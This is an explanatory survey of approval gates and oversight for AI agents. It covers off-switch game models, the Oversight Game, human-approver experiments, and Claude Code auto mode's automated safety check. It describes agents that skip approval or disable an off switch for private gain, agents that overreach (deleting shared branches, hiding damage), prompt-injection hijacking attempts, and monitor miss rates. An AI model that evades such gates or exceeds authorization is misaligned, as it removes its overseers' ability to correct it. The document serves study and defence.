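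Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving without checking from their ordinary work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described becoming less careful without noticing it at the time. One realised only when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Asking less often may not be enough to make people careful. In another part of Yan's experiment, an automated filter handled the safest actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46 percent of the overreach, slightly more than the people who saw every prompt. This is weak evidence against habituation, because 18 prompts may be too few to produce it.

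If attention does wear out, a gate that asks more often can stop fewer dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a tiring reviewer but does not test it on people. Anthropic's figures illustrate the idea. Suppose an approver stops 5 percent of dangerous commands when the gate asks about everything and 17 percent when it asks rarely. If the gate asked only about the riskiest actions and let 40 percent of the dangerous ones through without a prompt, the approver would stop 17 percent of the other 60 percent, or about 10 percent overall. That is twice as many as if the gate had asked about everything.

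*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a slower decline, in which people who only supervise lose the skills they need to supervise well. Their checks would then catch a smaller share of bad proposals, so checking would become less worthwhile even for someone who stayed attentive.

Lack of information has the same effect. Zhong and colleagues blame uninformative prompts in 31 of the 290 reports. For instance, a prompt for the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on sale show a raw command on a single line. The agent often doesn't reveal the damage afterwards either. In 68 percent of the reports that describe its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

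*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a full description of an action may leave out what the approver needs to know. Suppose an agent opens a customer list and later asks to email a supplier. Each step is ordinary, but the email could leak the list, and the request to send it doesn't mention that the agent opened the list. An approver who is shown every step could still miss the danger. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed a long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

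*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the approver saw mainly what the agent was doing. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI, and could let it continue or reject what it was doing.

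With the agent, participants avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the tasks, equally often in 4 and less often in 2. The share who avoided the ticked box rose from 33 to 80 percent. At most about a dozen people did each task in each condition, so the rates for individual tasks are rough.

The agent probably accounts for part of this result. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants who oversaw it avoided those five 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent when they worked alone.

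They often did so without recognising the manipulation. Many ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. An approver with little information can protect herself this way, but these participants lost nothing by refusing. A user who needed the purchase would have had more reason to let the agent continue.

Participants noticed manipulation less often when they watched the agent. They reported seeing none in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed misleading claims about the others. One said, "I did not even see other ones." In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these participants kept formal authority over the purchase, but the agent had real authority over which products they considered.

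## Whether the agent asks

An approver can check only the proposals that reach her. Some gates hold every action of a certain kind for approval, but often the agent decides for itself whether an action needs it. For example, a coding agent that finds an instruction ambiguous can ask the user what she meant, or it can pick one reading and carry on. Agents in the earlier models could not avoid the principal's veto, but an agent that can skip the gate will ask only if asking serves its goals better than acting without approval.

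### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice. They wanted to know whether an AI agent would let people switch it off. Almost any goal seems to give an agent a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the agent has an action in mind and three options:

- It can act without approval, for instance by disabling its off switch.
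- It can stop, which is worth 0 to the human.
- It can tell her what it would like to do and wait. She then allows the action or switches the agent off.

The last option is veto-based delegation with a default worth 0. The agent has no bias, since its only goal is to do what is best for the principal. But only she knows how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose the agent believes the action is worth +10 to the principal with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If it acts without asking, she gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average. If it asks, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and refuses when it is worth −20, so she gets 0.7 × 10, or 7 on average.

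Asking gains 7 over stopping, because the human allows the good actions, and 6 over acting without asking, because the human refuses the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, asking always beats the agent's next best option by the smaller of these two gains. This margin is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could be either good or bad. The agent needs no separate obedience rule, because a refusal is evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

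This depends on the agent wanting what she wants. Suppose it also gains 25 of its own whenever the action goes ahead. It then gets 26 on average by acting without asking and 0.7 × (10 + 25), or 24.5, by asking, so it acts, and her payoff falls from 7 to 1. In this example, a private gain below 20 would do no harm, because the agent would still agree with her that the bad action was not worth taking.

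### An approver who makes mistakes

Suppose the approver gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking then yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Asking is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If she approves everything, asking yields 1, the same as acting. If she approves every good action but stops only one bad action in ten, asking yields 1.6, and a small loss from interrupting her could cancel the gain of 0.6.

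A more confident agent tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting yields | Asking a faultless approver yields | Error rate above which the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its principal's preferences has no reason to ask anyone who might be wrong. Sometimes it is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler would make a poor supervisor, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

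An overconfident agent may act when it should ask. Suppose the approver errs 10 percent of the time, and the agent is 99 percent sure of actions that are good only 70 percent of the time. It acts without asking, and her average payoff is 1 instead of the 5.7 she would get if it asked. A designer could prevent this by making the agent less certain, but unnecessary doubt also lowers her payoff. If the actions are good 99 percent of the time but the agent thinks the figure is 70 percent, it asks, and her mistakes reduce her average payoff from 9.7 to 8.9. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Inducing the agent to ask reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because an agent that knows little about her preferences is also worse at picking a good proposal.

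Real approvers probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version of the game, she allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more random decisions. If β is 10, she wrongly refuses the +10 action 27 percent of the time and wrongly allows the −20 action 12 percent of the time, and asking yields 4.4. For an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

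σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability that she overrides the agent

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the principal's probability of allowing the action rises with its value. An override is any answer that differs from what the agent would have done alone. The second term is what the agent would lose if the principal's overrides were random. The agent therefore benefits from asking when it is unsure and the principal's answers depend strongly on the action's value to her.

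*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds the possibility that the human is not rational at all. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that an irrational human in that version always picks the worse option, which they find implausible. In the worked example, this assumption again gives 7 − 13e, where e is the probability that the human is irrational.

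In one version, the agent first learns what the human likes from her past choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. It then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. If she sometimes errs, the agent asks only if it is still unsure of her tastes. If asking carries any penalty, an agent that is certain of her tastes never asks, even if she is always right, because her answer can't change what it does.

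In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, an agent that kept only a single best estimate of the principal's tastes never asked, while agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, which they say includes ordinary neural networks. The problem comes from acting on a single estimate, so a neural network that also estimated its uncertainty would avoid it.

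An agent that learns from the principal's answers will have less and less reason to ask. It may also be able to learn her preferences in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about her preferences. If the agent had another source, it might disable its off switch, use that source to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself.

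### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything that matters, but at a real approval gate the agent may have read code or compared products that the approver has never seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may then do better by not asking, even if it is unbiased and the approver is perfectly rational.

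In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
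|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks but can't say which code it has. A user with version 1.0 expects a payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects +2 and approves, so the average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Asking about everything is worse because a user with version 1.0 refuses legacy code that would suit her computer, for fear that it is modern.

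A prompt that named the type of code would solve this, because she would approve only the two good combinations and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is one of the best policies if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, or if she already knows everything relevant that the agent knows. If the agent knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to ask.

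Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the agent ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, she initially sees only the first digit of the version number. The agent's best policy is to ask about both types, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, its best policy is to run one type without asking, and the average rises to 1.33. Letting the agent send a slightly more detailed message can also reduce how often it asks. A drop in the number of requests therefore does not by itself show that oversight has got worse.

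In these examples, acting without asking benefits the principal only if the payoffs include everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may omit something, in which case an agent that skips the gate to raise the payoff could do harm. They also assume that asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff and that the two parties meet once and coordinate perfectly. If the principal ignores what the agent's decision to ask implies, giving her more information can lower the payoff.

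### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study an agent that learns when to ask by trial and error. They start with an existing AI system whose behaviour stays fixed and which proposes an action at each step. A control layer around it chooses whether to "play", meaning to go ahead, or to "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses whether to "trust" or to "oversee". Their choices determine what happens:

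| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human's oversight process decides |

The oversight process can allow the action, replace it or shut the agent down, so the human has more than a veto. The off-switch game is the special case with a single decision, a human who always oversees, and a process that can only allow the action or shut the agent down.

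In Overman and Bayati's model, the human cannot override an agent that acts without asking. They chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on whether the agent asks. The rule would not suit a gate that the agent cannot skip.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which an agent that prefers to play does the human no harm. It has two assumptions:

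1. The game is a Markov potential game. This means that there is a single function, the potential, such that whenever either party changes its own policy, its expected payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. Each party's payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other party does.
2. The human's remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It rules out a human who benefits from the asking itself.

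Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one state and its payoff rises by 2. The human's policy hasn't changed, so the agent's remainder hasn't either, and the potential must have risen by 2. The human's payoff changes by that 2 plus the change in her remainder. Because that change is at least zero, she gains at least 2.

The proof is simple because the assumptions already tie the two parties' interests together. If the parties share the same payoffs, both assumptions hold, and the theorem reduces to the claim that what is good for one is good for the other. The theorem doesn't cover the agent with a private gain of 25 in the off-switch example. That agent gains 1.5 by acting without asking while the human loses 6, so at least one assumption must fail. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as requirements that a designer should build into the system, but making them hold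 is the hard part.

The second theorem assumes that both parties receive the same reward, which falls by a large amount for each unsafe action and by a small amount each time the agent asks and each time the human oversees. It also assumes that some pair of policies avoids unsafe actions entirely. Under these assumptions, one such pair has the lowest oversight cost of all safe pairs, and neither party can lower that cost by changing its own policy without making the system unsafe. To set this reward, the designer must be able to say which actions are unsafe in every state.

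This game can also have an unsafe equilibrium. If the human always trusts, asking carries a penalty and changes nothing, so the agent should always play. If the agent always plays, overseeing is equally pointless, so the human should always trust. Even if the agent is heading for disaster, neither party can prevent it by changing its policy alone. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that training will find it.

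### Training agents to ask

Overman and Bayati did find it in their two experiments. In one, a simple agent learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid along dirt paths. The researchers then put lava at three places on its route. Entering lava carried a penalty of 50 for both parties, while asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. When the simulated human oversaw, it made a random move that avoided lava, without knowing where the goal was.

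The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The agent asked at about half of its steps at first and at 28 percent by the end, and the human's rate of overseeing fell in the same way. The simulated human was worse at the task than the agent but could still keep it safe, because she only had to recognise lava.

In a second version, asking reduced only the agent's reward, by 0.05, and overseeing reduced only the human's, by 0.5. The agent learned to ask at about 40 percent of steps and the human to oversee at about 32 percent, and they still avoided all the lava. Overman and Bayati prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. If each party's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ at every step, an agent that gains by playing can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before.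 With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, this limit is 200, four times the penalty for entering lava, so the guarantee does little to explain the good result.

The other experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a short series of safe and risky steps. In one scenario, a user hosting a party from 8 PM asks the assistant to give smart lock access to everyone she invited by email. The risky steps are deciding who was invited and when their access should end, which she didn't say. Two separately trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human.

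| Average over ten training runs | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks, start of training | about 85% | 40–50% |
| Agent asks, after training | 99% | 4% |
| "Human" oversees, after training | 99.8% | 3% |

Training mainly taught the models to stop asking unnecessarily. In the worst run, the agent still asked at 19 percent of safe steps. The model was already good at spotting risky steps, perhaps because the descriptions made some of them easy to recognise. For instance, the smart lock description stated that the user had given no end time.

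No people took part, and the simulated human never made a mistake once she intervened, because any step that the agent asked about and the human oversaw was safe by design. If the agent goes ahead without checking the guest list, it has an 80 percent chance of making a mistake with a penalty of 40, so the average penalty is 32. Asking and overseeing avoid that risk for a combined penalty of 6. But if the human caught only 13.6 percent of mistakes, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment, oversight would reduce the average penalty from mistakes by 4.4 while still adding 6. The same training would then reward the agent for not asking.

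### When an ask should be a warning

The Oversight Game assumes that both parties know the situation and the payoffs. An extension, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, July 2026), drops this assumption. In this version, only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the agent knows how good its proposal is.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the human operator can't see. The robot doesn't know how much she minds accidents. For an operator who does mind, the grab is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance it is failing. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, overseeing subtracts nothing, and stopping the robot is worth 0.

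With no other information, she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49, from the grab, so she would approve it. She would refuse only if she thought the chance of a failing bracket was above 430/1,270, or about 34 percent. Suppose the robot finds that the bracket is failing. If she would approve anyway, asking lowers the payoff by 100 and achieves nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall into the aisle.

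The outcome changes if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then infers from the request that the bracket is failing, regardless of her earlier estimate of 30 percent, and refuses. The robot should ask if the chance that she minds accidents is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, this understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96 per proposal on average.

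In the file-deletion example, the user gives the right answers even if she ignores what a request implies. The warehouse operator, however, has to treat a request as a warning, which she can do only if the robot asks selectively. If it asked about every grab, she would learn nothing from being asked and would approve them all.

Tong's robot can only ask, but an agent that uses language could tell the operator that the bracket is failing. She would have good reason to believe it, because in this model she and the agent want the same thing. If the agent wanted something different, she would have to treat the warning as cheap talk.

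An operator who ignores the warning at first can still learn from accidents over repeated rounds, if the hazard persists. A failing bracket causes a fallen load or a dropped item 90 percent of the time and a sound one never does, so she would usually find out after one grab, but only through an accident. When outcomes are less informative, the expected number of rounds is roughly the distance between her current belief and the 34 percent threshold, measured in log odds, divided by the average information in each outcome.

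The robot can also ask even though the principal will approve this time, so that she takes the hazard into account from the next round on. Tong shows that asking in this case is better than never asking if the chance that she minds accidents is above the 12 percent threshold divided by the weight on the next round, which is about 13 percent for a weight of 0.9. Tong does not compare this with waiting for her to learn from accidents, and the best combination of the two is an open problem.

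## Approval gates in deployed AI agents

Developers usually build gates into the software around an agent that hold certain actions for approval, even when the agent would not have asked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers 21 agent products in use in April 2026. Of these, 15 could pause for a person's approval while they worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, such as particular folders, and 14 let users write rules for it.

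### Which actions wait

An approval gate must hold some actions, or it amounts to full delegation, but holding every action would overwhelm the approver with prompts. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) sort actions by reversibility and by impact, the damage an action would do if it were wrong. Actions that are easy to undo can usually go ahead. For example, Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, lets the agent edit files in the user's project without review because programmers can restore earlier versions.

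An action's impact depends largely on how many people it affects. Deleting test results from a laptop affects one person, while deleting them from a shared server may affect a whole company.

Neither criterion shows whether the user wanted the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project. The agent issued a command to delete matching branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Either command would have been fine if the user had named its exact target. The automated check therefore also tests whether the user authorized the action, meaning that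 they asked for the action itself and not only for the goal it serves.

Once a developer has sorted the actions, the gate in Huang and Zhou's design first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule permits, and refers everything else to a person. Because prohibitions come first, a ban on deleting cloud storage still holds if the user has also broadly pre-approved the tool that would do the deleting. Since a person decides the cases no rule covers, whoever writes the rules doesn't have to foresee every useful action. Having to do so was a weakness of fixed lists in the theory of rules announced in advance.

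The burden this design places on users depends on how many actions no rule covers. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a week of data from the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 percent of its actions, and users approved 97.1 percent of those requests. For every 1,000 actions, users answered 158 prompts and refused about five. In 13.4 percent of sessions, users had turned the prompts off from the start.

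More detailed rules would reduce the number of prompts, but Huang and Zhou warn that a very fine classification becomes a burden to maintain.

### What current products ask users to confirm

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Reading files in the project needs no approval. Auto mode has much longer lists. According to Anthropic, the check's default rules block these actions, among others:

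- sending sensitive data to an outside address
- releasing software to a company's live systems
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- overwriting the shared history of a project
- merging code that no person has approved
- switching off a test that guards security

The user can clear many of these blocks by approving the specific action. The agent needs no approval to install software that the project already lists as a requirement, fetch web pages, or delete jobs it started in the same session.

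Makers change these lists as they learn from use. Anthropic's engineering post gives pushing code directly to a project's main branch as an example of what the check blocks, but the company's current documentation lists this as allowed by default. A user who learned the old list would expect a prompt before such a push and not get one.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user tells Claude to wait for her review before deploying, the check blocks deployment until she lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that she has finished reviewing. The restriction exists only in the conversation and can disappear when the software condenses a long session, so Anthropic recommends a written rule where the user needs a guarantee. Her approvals must be specific, and each normally covers only one action. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block on overwriting shared history,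 because it doesn't identify the branch.

Personal agents work mostly with email, calendars and online accounts, and their makers tend to treat reading information differently from changing it. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* says that its agent, Work, stops before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an outside system. OpenAI lets the administrator of a company account choose settings under which ChatGPT asks before even reading information from a connected app, asks only before making changes, or approves low-risk actions by itself.

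OpenAI's dots also need approval for some actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy without asking, and starts a refund request "once you approve". Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet also need approval. For other actions, users define in advance what a dot may do alone. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for this and a separate check before a dot acts.

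When ChatGPT asks about an action in a connected app, the user may have more than two answers. According to OpenAI, she can refuse, allow the action once, or allow it together with all future low-risk actions on the same account. For some personal accounts, she can also choose "always allow". The broader permissions let her approve one action and set a rule for later ones with the same click, probably while she is thinking only about the first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* observes that such permissions accumulate because products have no systematic way of narrowing them later.

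Some approvals grant access instead of permitting an action. Since 2 December 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with its user's saved passwords once she agrees. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or she clears its cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). A user who approves a sign-in so that her dot can read one bill has therefore opened the account for longer than that task takes. To judge the request, she would have to consider everything the dot could do in the account. She can limit the damage afterwards through the app's new activity view, where users can monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

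### What the approver sees

A plan shows the approver more of what the agent intends than a prompt about a single command does. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, then presents a plan and normally edits nothing until the user approves it. When approving it, she chooses whether to review each edit or leave the rest to the automated check. The plan may therefore be the last thing she reviews, although the agent wrote it before trying any of the steps.

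Some products let users approve both the plan and the riskiest steps. Magentic-UI, a browsing agent from Microsoft, lets users rewrite the plan, take over the browser at any point, and approve actions they couldn't undo. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use it. In a task to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Another task was to order a pizza and side dishes, and one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket, when the basket contained two.

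Even an accurate log may not help an approver who can't connect its entries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. An approver with a complete log can discover the problem by finding the entry that shows where the file's contents came from and remembering the original instruction.

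The paper presents a display that shows her the connection. It quotes her instruction, shows the exact action the software will carry out, and describes the combined effect in a sentence or two: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give them to the auditor. She can open the log entries behind each statement. The display doesn't show whether the action breaks her instruction, so she still has to decide.

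*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested this display on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each saw one of four displays and ruled on 12 proposed actions, half of which violated the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
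| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The evidence that organizing those facts also helps is weaker. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the full log and 29 of 120 with the organized display. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Each display had only 20 users, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a link across several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display. A short statement may leave out too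 much in such cases.

The fuller displays also made people refuse more good actions. Approvals of good actions fell from 110 of 120 with the short description to 103 with the organized display. This would matter more at a real gate, where far fewer than half of the proposals are bad. If one proposal in 1,000 were bad and people responded as they did in the experiment, approvers would refuse about 190 more good actions and spend about 15 more hours reading for every additional bad action that the organized display stopped. That could be worthwhile before a payment to a new supplier or a change to a live database, but not before every command. A developer who wants approvers to see the cumulative effect of the agent's work therefore has to choose carefully which actions require approval.

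A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that lists what the task required and what the agent assumed, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent appeared to have met. Another 12 employees used both this display and the ordinary one to judge whether finished answers were correct. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73 percent with the ordinary display to 77 percent with the new one.

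The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but their average confidence in those mistakes was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. The study is too small to measure the size of this effect precisely, and its participants reviewed completed work instead of pending actions. Still, an approver who feels surer of a bad proposal has less reason to examine it further.

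In the 80-person experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the organized display than with the log. The source of the information may explain the difference. The organized display drew on a record of what the agent had done, whereas the green ticks followed the agent's own reasoning, so the approver saw a tick even if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. Nobody has yet tested how people respond when a statement of consequences is wrong, and the 80-person study calls for that experiment next.

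Software that can work out the consequences of an action can also block it without asking anyone. The same researchers tested their monitor, the program that produces the statements, on tasks in which the agent read material meant to mislead it. Two small open models carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 such runs. When the monitor could block actions, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

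The monitor detected 86 percent of violations that built up over several steps when it had a memory of earlier steps, but only 20 percent without it. If it couldn't trace where a file came from, it reported the action as unknown. In these tests it blocked unknown actions, but the researchers suggest sending them to a person with a description of the missing evidence.

### Letting a model approve

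In Claude Code's auto mode, each action passes through up to three tiers:

1. The software lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with actions the user has pre-approved. It sets aside pre-approvals so broad that they would permit almost any command.
2. It lets through edits to files inside the project.
3. A second AI model reviews nearly everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

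The model reviews an action in two stages. It first decides quickly whether to allow the action, under instructions to block it if in doubt. If the model allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions need only the first stage, so the check adds little delay.

The model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent might use them to persuade the model to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which could contain instructions from an attacker. In the terms of the advice model, the check ignores cheap talk and judges the proposal itself.

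When Anthropic tested other combinations, the model caught less overreach if it was given the agent's explanations and the results of its actions. It missed the least overreach when given only the actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly requested, because the actions alone didn't show what users had authorized. With the chosen combination, however, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the model can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

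Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Quick answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the second stage, the check wrongly blocks far fewer actions but lets more bad ones through. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, only about one block in 90 would be justified using the quick answer alone, and users would soon stop taking blocks seriously. With both stages, about one in six would be justified. The 17 percent rate of missed bad actions is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent.

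In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct such mistakes by changing the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

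Anthropic intended auto mode for people who had turned approval prompts off. It acknowledged that the mode's check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It later extended the mode to ordinary users after an experiment in which an updated version of the check stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 testers did.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has since looked for weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response and reports that the check's miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the gate's effectiveness, because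 such attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time even with permission checks off.

### What happens after a block

When the model blocks an action, the agent normally learns which rule it broke and looks for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic instructs the agent not to try to get around the limit. Mistaken blocks are tolerable because the agent can try again, and one more attempt is usually enough. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

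After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. Auto mode blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, so three such blocks in a row would almost never happen if they were independent. A run of blocks therefore suggests a persistent cause. The agent may be repeatedly trying to do something it shouldn't, or the model may lack the information that the user trusts a certain server. Anthropic considers the second explanation the usual one. A person can tell these causes apart more easily than the model can.

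However, there may be nobody there to answer. When auto mode was new, an unattended run ended at this point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working but still doesn't run the blocked action.

The check also covers agents that delegate to other agents. A helper agent takes its instructions from the main agent, so any task it receives could look as if the user had authorized it. The model reviews the task before the helper starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. When the helper finishes, the model reviews its work and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

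### Who the principal is now

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organizations that use its settings for American health-privacy law.

The user remains the principal, because the agent's actions should serve her interests, but she is no longer the approver. She has delegated her veto to a second agent, and other people have set many of the rules for using it. Anthropic wrote the instructions for interpreting actions and consent. The user or her employer can specify which systems to trust, what to block and what to exempt. An employer can also forbid actions even if the user requests them. By default, Anthropic applies this kind of prohibition to sending code or passwords to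 outsiders.

In auto mode, the user can no longer refuse an action merely because she doesn't like it. The automated check blocks only dangerous or unauthorized actions. If a coding agent tends to write more complicated programs than its user wants, every one of its edits will pass. For such biases, auto mode is constrained delegation, and the user can correct them only by reviewing the finished work or stopping the agent.

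The check also can't use information that only she knows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* argues that some requests are ambiguous in ways no model could resolve, because the user never mentioned the missing fact. It also warns of a circular dependency when one language model guards another, since an attack that fools the agent might also fool its guard. Anthropic partly addresses this by hiding web pages and files from the guard model. The paper found no product in April 2026 that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that people were indispensable. The spread of auto mode has weakened that argument, but the one about ambiguity still holds.

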